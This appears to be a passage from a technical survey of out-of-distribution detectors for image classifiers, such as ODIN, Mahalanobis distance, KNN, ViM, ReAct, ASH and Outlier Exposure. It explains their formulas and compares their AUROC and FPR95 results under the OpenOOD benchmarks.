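Liang and colleagues found that the largest logit's leads over the others tend to be both larger on average and more uneven for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. A CIFAR-10 image of a dog gets a fairly high logit for cat but a low one for truck, whereas an unfamiliar image may have one high logit and nearly equal values for the rest. Uneven leads lower the score, and raising the temperature removes most of this effect. The benefit levels off above a temperature of about 100.

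*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this effect as a return from softmax to the logits. The return is only partial, because adding the same number to every logit still doesn't change the score.

ODIN's other step changes the image slightly before scoring it:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_k(x;T)\big)$$

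The detector runs the image through the network and computes, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the top probability. It then shifts every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this probability, runs the altered image through the network and records the new top probability. A well-known attack does the reverse, using small shifts to lower the probability of the correct class.

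The shift raises the score of nearly every image, but familiar images gain more. To a first approximation, the logarithm of the score increases by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients, and Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

ODIN's gains vary widely with the network and the test images. For a DenseNet (another convolutional design) trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC against shrunken ImageNet photographs rose from 70.4% to 90.7%. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC against cropped ImageNet photographs rose only from 92.9% to 94.2%. The gain was also small when the unfamiliar classes came from the same collection as the familiar ones. A DenseNet trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested on the other 20 had an AUROC of 76.6% with MSP and 77.8%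 with ODIN. In the main experiments, Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from each OOD collection.

### Choosing among the logits

Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) design a logit-based detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, starting from how MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score differ. All three scores rise with the largest logit, but high values among the other logits lower the MSP, leave the maximum logit unchanged and raise the energy score.

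Which of these works best depends on the network. The table gives the average FPR95 of the three scores on ImageNet classifiers.

| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.8% | 80.3% | 86.1% |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.2% | 47.9% | 48.7% |

Their detector, ATLI, therefore chooses the other logits to use, and the sign of each, separately for every network. It sorts an image's logits from largest to smallest and standardises each rank by its mean and standard deviation on training images. Writing $z'_{(i)}$ for the standardised $i$-th largest logit, the score is

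$$S_{\text{ATLI}}(x) = z'_{(1)} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} s_i \, z'_{(i)}$$

where $M$ is the chosen set of ranks and each $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$.

Shijo and colleagues choose the ranks and signs using artificial outliers instead of real OOD images. Half of the outliers are equal blends of two training images from different classes, and half are synthetic feature vectors from the edges of the training distribution. They measure how well the logit at each rank separates the outliers from training images and keep the best 10% of ranks (100 of 1,000 for ImageNet). A rank gets a plus sign if its average logit is at least as high on training images as on the outliers.

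Over six ImageNet classifiers and six OOD collections, ATLI had an average AUROC of 86.9%, compared with 82.1% for MSP, and an average FPR95 of 47.8%, compared with 58.3%. It needed only 1,000 training images to set up. But its automatic choice of ranks is not always the best. On MobileNetV3, using ranks 10 to 80 instead lowered the FPR95 from 65.4% to 60.8%.

### Mahalanobis distance

The logits don't preserve all the information in the features. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer but only 1,000 logits, each a weighted sum of the features. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *ViM* that features can therefore change in ways that leave every logit the same. A detector that uses the features directly can detect such changes.

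Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image's features lie from the nearest class. They first compute the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. The score for an image with features $h$ is

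$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the features usually vary in each direction. Suppose features within a class have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another. A shift of 5 from the class mean adds 25 to the squared distance if it is in the first direction, but only 0.25 if it is in the second.

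The method assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same spread for all classes. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that such features would lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, but a softmax classifier can have features of any shape. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on a trained network's features, and the test rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class.

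The full detector also shifts the pixels to raise the score, as ODIN does, and combines distances from several layers of the network. A small classifier trained on held-out examples sets the weight of each layer. The table shows how much each part contributes for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 96.7% |
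| Mahalanobis distance, last layer only | 93.9% |
| The same with shifted pixels | 98.3% |
| The same with several layers | 98.4% |
| The same with both | 99.1% |

Without the additions, the distance accounted for about four of the nine points gained over MSP and did worse than ODIN. House numbers are also far-OOD for a network trained on animals and vehicles.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tested the last-layer distance on harder cases and found that it performed worse than MSP. With a CIFAR-100 network and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, only the 120 directions in which the features varied most separated the two datasets. The remaining directions gave similar distances for both datasets, but these still added to the total and obscured the difference.

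Their remedy is to subtract the distance $\text{MD}_0$ to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class:

$$S_{\text{RMD}}(x) = -\min_c \big(\text{MD}_c(x) - \text{MD}_0(x)\big)$$

Here $\text{MD}_c$ is the squared distance to class $c$. In a direction unrelated to the classes, the two distances are nearly equal and cancel. In a simulation where familiar and unfamiliar points differed in only one direction, using the relative distance raised AUROC from 83% to 100%.

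| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Genomics | New genomic classes | 66.5% | 53.1% | 69.0% |

The corrected distance does much better than the plain one, but it beats MSP by less than one point on both image tests and by 2.5 points on the genomics test.

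*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) identifies another cause of poor results. In some networks, the length of the feature vector varies widely, which seriously violates the Gaussian assumption. Scaling every feature vector to length one before computing the distance consistently improved results in tests with 44 ImageNet-scale models.

### Nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoid any assumption about the shape of the classes. Their detector, usually called KNN, stores the features of the training images and measures how far a new image is from its $k$-th nearest neighbour among them:

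$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert u - u_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad u = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $u_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest stored vector. They use a $k$ of 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. With a large $k$, one odd training photograph can't make an unfamiliar image look familiar.

Scaling the vectors to length one is essential, and on ImageNet it lowered FPR95 by 61 points. Familiar images usually have longer feature vectors, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions, so without scaling, familiar images seem far from their neighbours. After scaling, the squared distance between two vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The distance then depends only on direction, although the signal in the vectors' lengths is lost.

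On CIFAR-10, KNN raised the average AUROC over five datasets from 90.9% to 94.6%. On ImageNet, it raised the average from 82.0% to 84.4%, but the results on individual datasets make this gain less convincing.

| Unfamiliar images (ImageNet classifier) | MSP | KNN |
|---|---|---|
| Nature photographs (iNaturalist) | 87.7% | 85.9% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 80.9% | 80.1% |
| Scenes (Places) | 79.8% | 74.1% |
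| Textures | 79.6% | 97.4% |

All of the improvement came from textures, and KNN did worse than MSP on the other three collections. The abstract instead reports a 24.8-point drop in FPR95 compared with a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, not MSP. That result is for a network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of images in the same class together. KNN reached an AUROC of 90.9% on this network, so the way a network learns its features can matter as much as the score.

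### ViM

Wang and colleagues found that scores based on features did well on textures but less well on nature photographs, where subtle differences between similar classes matter. Their detector, ViM (virtual-logit matching), combines features and logits by giving the classifier an artificial extra class for unfamiliar images.

They first find the main directions in which the training features vary. Any feature vector then splits into a part that lies along these directions and a leftover part $r$, called the residual. An image with an unusual combination of features tends to have a long residual. The logit of the extra class is

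$$z_0 = \alpha \lVert r \rVert$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales $z_0$ so that its average on training images equals the average of their largest ordinary logits. Without this scaling, the residual could have almost no effect on the softmax or dominate it. ViM applies softmax to all $K+1$ logits and uses the probability of the extra class to measure how unfamiliar the image is.

If the pickup, with logits 10, 9 and 0, has an extra logit of 8, the extra class gets a probability of 0.09. For an unfamiliar image with the same three ordinary logits but an extra logit of 14, that probability is 0.98. MSP, the maximum logit and the energy score could not separate the two images, because each score is the same for both.

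Rearranging the formula shows that ViM is the energy score with a penalty for the residual. It ranks images in the same order as

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = S_{\text{energy}}(x) - \alpha \lVert r \rVert$$

with higher values for familiar images. On BiT, a large pretrained network, Wang and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 90.9% over four collections, 4.3 points above the best competing detector. In the later experiments by Shijo and colleagues, ViM averaged 86.7% over six networks and MSP 82.1%, which puts ViM only 0.2 points behind ATLI.

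### Editing the activations: ReAct and ASH

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, noticed that unfamiliar images often activate a few features in the last hidden layer far more strongly than familiar images do. These spikes can produce a large logit and make the image look familiar. ReAct therefore caps each feature at a limit $c$ and computes the logits from the capped features:

$$\bar{h}_j = \min(h_j, c)$$

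Suppose the dog class has weights 1, 1 and 2 on three features. An unfamiliar image with activations 0.5, 0.8 and 6 has a dog logit of 13.3, while a real dog with activations 0.9, 0.8 and 1 has a logit of only 3.7. Capping each activation at $c = 1$ lowers the unfamiliar image's logit to 3.3, below the dog's unchanged 3.7.

This observation seems to conflict with Dietterich and Guyer's finding that images of new classes strongly activate fewer features. Both findings can be true if most features respond weakly to an unfamiliar image and a few respond much too strongly.

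ReAct must be combined with a score, which is applied to the new logits. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the average AUROC over four collections was as follows.

| Score | Without ReAct | With ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Energy | 86.2% | 93.0% |

The best combination is 11 points above plain MSP, with about four points coming from using energy and seven from the cap. But on CIFAR-10, the cap added less than one point to the energy score.

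Sun and colleagues set the limit $c$ so that 90% of activations on familiar images fall below it, a percentage they chose by testing on images of random noise. With 99% of activations below the limit, the energy score's AUROC was 90.5%. With 65%, it fell to 74.1%, well below the result with no cap. The cap also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by using the original features to predict the label and the capped ones only for detection.

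ASH, short for "activation shaping", edits the features in the opposite way. As Shijo and colleagues describe it, ASH prunes a share of the activations near the end of the network. In its simplest form it sets the smaller ones to zero and keeps the rest:

$$\tilde{h}_j = \begin{cases} h_j & \text{if } h_j \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $t$ is a chosen percentile of that image's own activations. The idea is that the strongest activations carry most of the useful evidence, while the many weak ones mainly add noise. Like ReAct, ASH passes the edited features on to the final layer and usually scores the result with energy.

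Two successors, SCALE and LTS, leave the features intact and multiply all of an image's logits by a factor that depends on its strongest activations. Because the factor is positive, the largest logit stays the largest, and the classifier's labels don't change.

### Outlier Exposure

The detectors so far work with whatever features and logits ordinary training happens to produce. Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2018, trains the classifier to be uncertain about a large collection of unrelated images. Its loss has one term for familiar images and another for outliers:

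$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x_{\text{in}}) \;+\; \lambda \left( -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i(x_{\text{out}}) \right)$$

averaged over both sets of images. The familiar term is the usual one and rewards a high probability for the correct class $y$. The outlier term is smallest when all $K$ classes have equal probability. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two.

The classifier of dogs, cars and trucks gave a cat image the logits 2, 0.5 and 0, which correspond to a dog probability of 0.74. If the image were used as a training outlier, its outlier term would be 1.47. The minimum is 1.10, reached when all three probabilities are equal, so training would push the logits towards each other. The hope is that the network will also become less confident about kinds of image that were not among the outliers.

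Liu and colleagues reran Outlier Exposure to compare it with their own method. They continued training existing networks for ten passes through the data, with 128 in-distribution images and 256 outliers in each step. They took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, after removing every image that also appeared in CIFAR. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC of MSP rose from 90.9% to 98.3%, FPR95 fell from 51.0% to 8.5%, and classification error rose from 5.2% to 5.3%. On CIFAR-100, AUROC rose from 75.5% to 85.2%.

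These gains are much larger than the energy score's on the same networks, but the comparison is uneven. A huge web collection probably contains scenes, textures and numbers like those in the test sets, so some of the "unfamiliar" test images may have resembled the outliers used in training.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the outlier term with one based on energy. The new term penalises the network when a familiar image's energy score falls below one limit or an outlier's score rises above a second, lower limit, which opens a gap between the two groups' scores. This brought AUROC to 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 88.5% on CIFAR-100.

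*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution of this energy-based training ranks images in exactly the same order as a two-way classifier trained to tell the familiar images from the outlier collection. On this analysis, the choice of outliers is central, because the detector learns what separates those two particular collections.

Collecting suitable outliers takes effort, so Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make them by applying simple transformations to the training images. The transformed images lie somewhere between familiar and unfamiliar, and training on them builds an "energy barrier" between the two.

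### LogitNorm

LogitNorm changes the training loss without using outliers. In ordinary training, a network can keep lowering its loss on images it already classifies correctly by scaling up all its logits. For example, doubling the logits 8, 2 and 1 raises the MSP from 0.997 to 0.99999. Ordinary training therefore encourages high confidence on all images, including unfamiliar ones.

LogitNorm divides the list of logits $z$ by its length before applying softmax in the loss:

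$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y / (\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / (\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}$$

where $\tau$ is a fixed temperature. Doubling every logit now has no effect on the loss, so the network can only improve by changing their proportions. The trained network needs no special detector and works with MSP.

### What each detector needs

A detector is usable only if its operator has enough access to the classifier. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three levels of access: the outputs alone, the outputs and gradients, and every internal layer. A customer of an online classification service may receive only the outputs, and so could not use most of the detectors above.

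| Detector | Access | Preparation | Extra work for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, maximum logit, energy | Logits | None | Almost none |
| ODIN | Logits and gradients | Tuning of $T$ and $\varepsilon$ | A gradient and a second run of the network |
| ATLI | Logits, and features during preparation | Training images and artificial outliers | Sorting the logits |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | Features | Class averages and a matrix of variation | A distance to every class |
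| Relative Mahalanobis | Features | The same, plus one Gaussian for all the data | One further distance |
| KNN | Features | Stored training features | A search for neighbours |
| ViM | Features and logits | Main feature directions and $\alpha$ | One projection |
| ReAct, ASH | Features and final-layer weights | A limit or pruning percentage | Recomputing the logits |
| Outlier Exposure | The whole network, for retraining | Outlier images and further training | None |
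| LogitNorm | The whole network, for training | Training with the new loss | None |

All the detectors also need some familiar images to set the threshold.

In their nearest-neighbour experiments on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues measured about 7 milliseconds per image for MSP, 10 for KNN and 36 for Mahalanobis distance. KNN's memory use is a bigger drawback than its extra time, because storing 2,048 features for each of 1.2 million training images takes roughly 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Using a random 1% of the images worked equally well, with an AUROC of 84.6%, and reduced the time to 7 milliseconds.

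## What OpenOOD found under one protocol

Published results for different detectors are hard to compare because the designers chose their own networks and test images. Zhang and colleagues charted the test settings of more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern in which image collections counted as unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues add that some researchers reported results only on datasets where their method did well, and that researchers using the same datasets sometimes prepared the images differently. OpenOOD removes most of these differences by running every detector on the same images and, where possible, on the same trained classifiers.

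### The first version: 35 methods, one run each

For the first version, in 2022, Yang and colleagues implemented 35 methods. Most came from OOD detection, anomaly detection (which looks for faults such as a scratch on a factory part), and open-set recognition (which divides the classes of a single image collection into known and unknown ones). A few came from research on model uncertainty and data augmentation. Four of the nine benchmarks were for OOD detection.

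Every method used a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR benchmarks, a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a much smaller network on handwritten digits. Methods that change the training ran for 100 passes through the data. If a method had an adjustable setting, Yang and colleagues tried only the five most common values and kept the one with the highest AUROC on a separate set of validation images. For temperature scaling on ImageNet, they tried temperatures of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

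Over the four OOD benchmarks, MSP averaged an AUROC of 81.9% on near-OOD images and 87.9% on far-OOD images. KNN did better, with 86.9% and 92.4%. More than half of its near-OOD lead came from ImageNet, where it scored 80.8% against MSP's 69.3%. On CIFAR-100 it was slightly behind MSP, 79.9% to 80.1%. The difference was smaller over four open-set tests, where MSP averaged 83.9% and KNN, the best post-hoc method, averaged 85.5%.

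Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each method only once, for lack of computing power, so their results don't show how much scores vary between training runs. Some results also reflect the set-up more than the method. Outlier Exposure had a near-OOD AUROC of 63.7% on CIFAR-100, far below MSP, and its classifier labelled 51.4% of the familiar images correctly, compared with 77.1% for the standard one. Its training outliers were the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, which contains some familiar classes. Yang and colleagues note that they had not tuned the method for such outliers.

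### What changed in v1.5

Zhang and colleagues also found that those outliers shared classes with the OOD test sets, which turns detection into ordinary supervised classification. In v1.5, released in June 2023 and revised in 2024, the outliers for training, tuning and testing come from different classes.

The new version focuses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that takes less compute to experiment with. Zhang and colleagues also dropped two sets of shrunken photographs that Liang and colleagues had used to test ODIN, because the resizing left obvious traces that make detection trivial.

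For CIFAR, OpenOOD v1.5 tunes on 1,000 familiar test images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes, and keeps the other 9,000 familiar images for the final test. For ImageNet-1K, it tunes on 5,000 familiar images and 1,763 unfamiliar ones from OpenImage-O, which leaves 45,000 familiar images for the test. The code tries each value in a list of settings and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the tuning images. This is much stricter than tuning on the test images, but it is still generous because the unfamiliar tuning images come from the same collections as some of the test images. The operator of a real system may have nothing so similar to tune on.

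Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods. On the three smaller benchmarks, they trained each classifier three times and reported the average and standard deviation. On ImageNet-1K, they used a single publicly available ResNet-50. Designers of new detectors can download the same trained classifiers from the project's code repository, OpenOOD (2022).

### MSP against 19 post-hoc detectors

The table compares MSP with the best post-hoc detector on each test in v1.5. The last column comes from comparing MSP with every other post-hoc detector in Zhang and colleagues' full results. There are 19 of these, or 18 on ImageNet-1K, where one has no result.

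| Test | MSP | Best post-hoc detector | Lead in points | Detectors above MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD, CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 90.64% (KNN) | 2.61 | 4 of 19 |
| Near-OOD, CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 81.05% (maximum logit) | 0.78 | 4 of 19 |
| Near-OOD, ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 83.69% (temperature scaling) | 0.35 | 1 of 19 |
| Near-OOD, ImageNet-1K | 76.02% | 78.17% (ASH) | 2.15 | 6 of 18 |
| Far-OOD, CIFAR-10 | 90.73% | 93.48% (ViM) | 2.75 | 6 of 19 |
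| Far-OOD, CIFAR-100 | 77.76% | 82.92% (relative Mahalanobis) | 5.16 | 11 of 19 |
| Far-OOD, ImageNet-200 | 90.13% | 93.90% (ASH) | 3.77 | 10 of 19 |
| Far-OOD, ImageNet-1K | 85.23% | 95.74% (ASH) | 10.51 | 14 of 18 |

On near-OOD images, other methods beat MSP in only 15 of 75 comparisons, and always by less than three points. On far-OOD images, they beat it in 41 of 75, and the largest lead is more than ten points.

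Several detectors that had done very well in their designers' own tests did badly under OpenOOD's protocol. On CIFAR-10, ODIN scored below MSP on both near-OOD images (82.87%) and far-OOD images (87.96%). The Mahalanobis detector that uses only the last layer scored 55.44% on ImageNet-1K near-OOD images, not far above chance.

Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 99.1% for their full detector, which combines several layers, on a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023), which breaks down the v1.5 results by image collection, lists the multi-layer version at 66.6% on house numbers, 99.2% on handwritten digits and 52.5%, barely above chance, on photographs of scenes. The comparison with Lee and colleagues' result isn't exact because the training and tuning images differ, but a detector whose performance varies this much between collections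 is hard to rely on.

### The one rival that always came out ahead

Temperature scaling appears to be the only post-hoc method in the OpenOOD v1.5 results with a higher AUROC than MSP on all eight tests. It differs little from MSP, since it only rescales the logits and still uses the largest softmax probability as the score.

| | Near-OOD lead over MSP | Far-OOD lead over MSP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
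| CIFAR-100 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1.12 | 2.33 |

On CIFAR-10 the leads are smaller than the variation between training runs. The near-OOD averages are 88.09% and 88.03%, with standard deviations of 0.31 and 0.25 points. Both methods use the same three classifiers, so the difference between them may vary less across runs than those deviations suggest, but we can't tell from the published averages. On ImageNet-200 the near-OOD lead of 0.35 points is several times the standard deviation of either method, so it is probably real, though too small to matter much in practice.

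The lead also disappears on CIFAR-10 under FPR95, the other common measure, where lower is better. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) lists FPR95 for the v1.5 tests on the three smaller benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, MSP has a near-OOD FPR95 of 48.2%, compared with 51.0% for temperature scaling. On far-OOD images, the figures are 31.7% and 33.5%.

The energy score's AUROC on CIFAR-10 far-OOD images is slightly higher than that of MSP, 91.2% to 90.7%, but its FPR95 is ten points worse, at 41.7%. Liu and colleagues, using a different network and other test images, had found that energy greatly improved FPR95 on CIFAR-10. Denipitiyage and colleagues define FPR95 with ID images as the positive class, while OpenOOD v1.5 does the reverse, so their figures are safest for comparing methods within their own tables.

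### Where other detectors clearly win

On ImageNet-1K far-OOD images, 14 of the 18 newer post-hoc detectors beat MSP, most of them by several points. When a familiar image is paired at random with an unfamiliar one, MSP scores the unfamiliar image as more familiar about 15% of the time, compared with about 4% for ASH.

ASH's gain doesn't depend on a single collection either. *Neuron Activation Coverage* reports that ASH scored 97.1% on nature photographs, 96.9% on textures and 93.3% on the varied pictures of OpenImage-O. KNN, which averaged 90.2%, was less consistent, scoring 97.1% on textures but only 86.4% and 87.0% on the other two. The original KNN experiments showed a similar pattern.

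Retraining the classifier helps most on small images. RotPred, which also trains the classifier to predict how far an image has been rotated, reached 92.68% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD images. LogitNorm reached 96.74% on CIFAR-10 far-OOD images, six points above MSP. On CIFAR-100 far-OOD images, RotPred scored 88.40%, more than ten points above MSP. These gains didn't carry over to harder tests. RotPred scored almost four points below MSP on CIFAR-100 near-OOD images. On ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues tested nine retraining methods that don't use outliers, and none beat MSP on near-OOD images. They suggest that the more complicated training may need larger networks or more time.

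Outlier Exposure has the highest near-OOD AUROC in the v1.5 results on all three benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues tested it.

| | MSP, near-OOD | Outlier Exposure, near-OOD | MSP, far-OOD | Outlier Exposure, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 94.82% | 90.73% | 96.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 88.30% | 77.76% | 81.41% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 84.84% | 90.13% | 89.02% |

Its lead of eight points on CIFAR-100 near-OOD images is ten times that of the best post-hoc detector. However, the training outliers resemble some of the test images, which Zhang and colleagues give as the reason for the high score. To build the outlier set for CIFAR, they started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to the CIFAR classes. The remaining 597 share no class with the test images, but they come from the same source as Tiny ImageNet, one of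 the two near-OOD test sets.

The near-OOD average of 88.30% on CIFAR-100 doesn't show how far the benefit of Outlier Exposure extends. The average covers Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so if detection of Tiny ImageNet were perfect, an AUROC of 76.6% on CIFAR-10 would be enough to produce it. The far-OOD results suggest that the benefit fades as the test images become less like the training outliers. In those results, Outlier Exposure scores below MSP on ImageNet-200. On CIFAR-100 it scores below KNN, ViM and relative Mahalanobis distance, none of which needs outliers for training.

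An operator who can collect images similar to the ones the system will have to reject should probably still use them. The result is weaker evidence of how well a system would reject images nobody thought to collect.

### Running time

Zhang and colleagues timed the detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. MSP, the maximum logit and ReAct added almost nothing to the network's running time. ASH and KNN were among the methods that could take orders of magnitude longer, which Zhang and colleagues think may seriously limit their use.

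These timings probably depend heavily on the code and the number of stored features. Sun and colleagues had found KNN only a few milliseconds slower per image than MSP. Yang and colleagues reported that in the first OpenOOD version, on the much smaller CIFAR-100, the whole KNN experiment took 85 seconds and the MSP experiment 77. ViM took 56 seconds even though it does more work than MSP, so small differences in these timings don't reliably show which method is faster.

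Retraining takes much longer. In the same experiments, LogitNorm took 8,308 seconds, or more than two hours. VOS, which trains the network with synthetic outliers, took over nine hours and had a lower AUROC than MSP on both groups of CIFAR-100 tests. But a network needs this training only once, while a slow score adds time for every image.

### Significant progress or no single winner

Yang and colleagues concluded from the first version that the field "has progressed significantly over the past few years". They noted that the older Mahalanobis detector did well on handwritten digits but poorly on CIFAR, while KNN did well on digits, CIFAR and ImageNet. A year later, Zhang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first version, reported first that no single detector won across the benchmarks and that a detector's rank could change greatly from one dataset to the next. With v1.5's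 near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, KNN dropped to 71.10%, almost five points below MSP.

On every test in OpenOOD v1.5, at least one later detector beats MSP, and on far-OOD images the best one usually does so by a useful margin. But the best detector differs from test to test. ASH leads on three of the eight tests, yet on CIFAR-10 it scores 75.27% on near-OOD images and 78.49% on far-OOD images, both about 12 points below MSP.

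With the eight tests weighted equally, ASH has an average AUROC of 82.8%, below MSP's 83.9%, even though it has the largest single win in the table. ReAct has the highest average of any post-hoc detector, 85.5%. Equal weighting is arbitrary, and someone who works only with large photographs could reasonably ignore the CIFAR results. Still, someone who had to choose one post-hoc detector for all eight tests could have gained at most about 1.6 points over MSP.

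A small experiment outside classification had a similar result. Zhang and colleagues applied three scores to a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of the face. The network assigns a probability to each age from 0 to 100, so MSP and the logit scores work unchanged. MSP and energy each did worse than chance on one of two collections of unfamiliar images. On textures, MSP had an AUROC of 58% and energy 45%, while on scenes MSP had 40% and energy 64%.

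Zhang and colleagues partly attribute the lack of a clear winner to inconsistent evaluation. A designer who tests a detector only on ImageNet is unlikely to notice that it fails on CIFAR. Another explanation may be that no fixed score can do well everywhere, because classifiers respond differently to different kinds of unfamiliar images. The v1.5 results can't separate the two explanations because every detector tested predates the benchmark.

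### SCALE and ISH

OpenOOD put its public leaderboard online in June 2023, with the release of v1.5. The page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers six benchmarks and 40 methods, and accepts new entries. It states that despite more than 100 papers in six years, "it is still unclear which approaches really work". Many designers of newer detectors have since used the v1.5 tests, so readers can track the gap between newer detectors and MSP over time.

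The largest improvement on ImageNet-1K came from a closer look at ASH. One version of ASH, called ASH-S, also multiplies the activations that remain after pruning by a factor. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, tested the two steps separately. Zeroing the weak activations made detection steadily worse as they removed more of them, and the multiplication accounted for all of the benefit. Their detector, SCALE, therefore keeps every activation and multiplies them all by

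$$e^{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the strongest activations}}$$

where the strongest activations are the top 15%. To see the effect with only four activations, count the top two as the strongest. If a familiar image has activations 3, 3, 2 and 2, then $r$ is 10/6 and the factor is 5.3. If an unfamiliar image has 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, then $r$ is 6/5 and the factor is 3.3. The familiar image gets the larger boost because its activations are spread more evenly. Xu and colleagues prove that familiar images will tend to have larger factors when activations follow a bell curve with negative values cut off at zero, and when the average activation, relative to the spread, is higher for familiar images.

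On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, SCALE had a near-OOD AUROC of 81.36%, compared with 76.02% for MSP and 79.63% for ASH-S, and a far-OOD AUROC of 96.53%.

Xu and colleagues' second method, ISH, also uses the factor in training. It trains the classifier for ten more passes and gives images with large factors more influence on the final layer. With SCALE as the score, it reached an AUROC of 84.01% on near-OOD images and 96.79% on far-OOD images. About half of the near-OOD improvement over SCALE alone seems to come from the extra training, because ten more ordinary passes raised near-OOD AUROC to 82.67%.

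Xu and colleagues' CIFAR results look just as good, with an AUROC of 97.3% for SCALE and 92.5% for MSP on CIFAR-10, but they come from a DenseNet tested on six older image collections rather than from the v1.5 tests. Those collections include shrunken photographs of the kind that Zhang and colleagues had removed. ASH also scored 96.6% on them, but below 80% on CIFAR-10 in v1.5. SCALE's ImageNet-1K figures are therefore much better evidence than its CIFAR figures.

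### NAC-UE and GEN

NAC-UE, the detector in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, checks whether an image puts the network's neurons into states that are common among training images. A neuron's state is its output multiplied by a gradient, which measures how much that output affects the network's confidence. The detector records how often each state occurs, using 1,000 training images for a ResNet. It then gives each neuron in a new image a coverage value:

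$$\Phi = \frac{\min(\kappa, r)}{r}$$

where $\kappa$ is how densely training images fill that state and $r$ is the density that counts as full coverage. A very common state gets 1 and a state that never occurred gets 0. The score averages these values over the neurons in each layer and adds up the layers.

The main experiments use only the far-OOD collections from v1.5. NAC-UE had an average AUROC of 94.60% on CIFAR-10, 86.98% on CIFAR-100 and 95.29% on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50. The two CIFAR averages are the highest of any post-hoc method covered so far, but ASH is slightly better on ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-100, NAC-UE scored about 93% on handwritten digits but 73.1% on scenes, below KNN's 79.4%.

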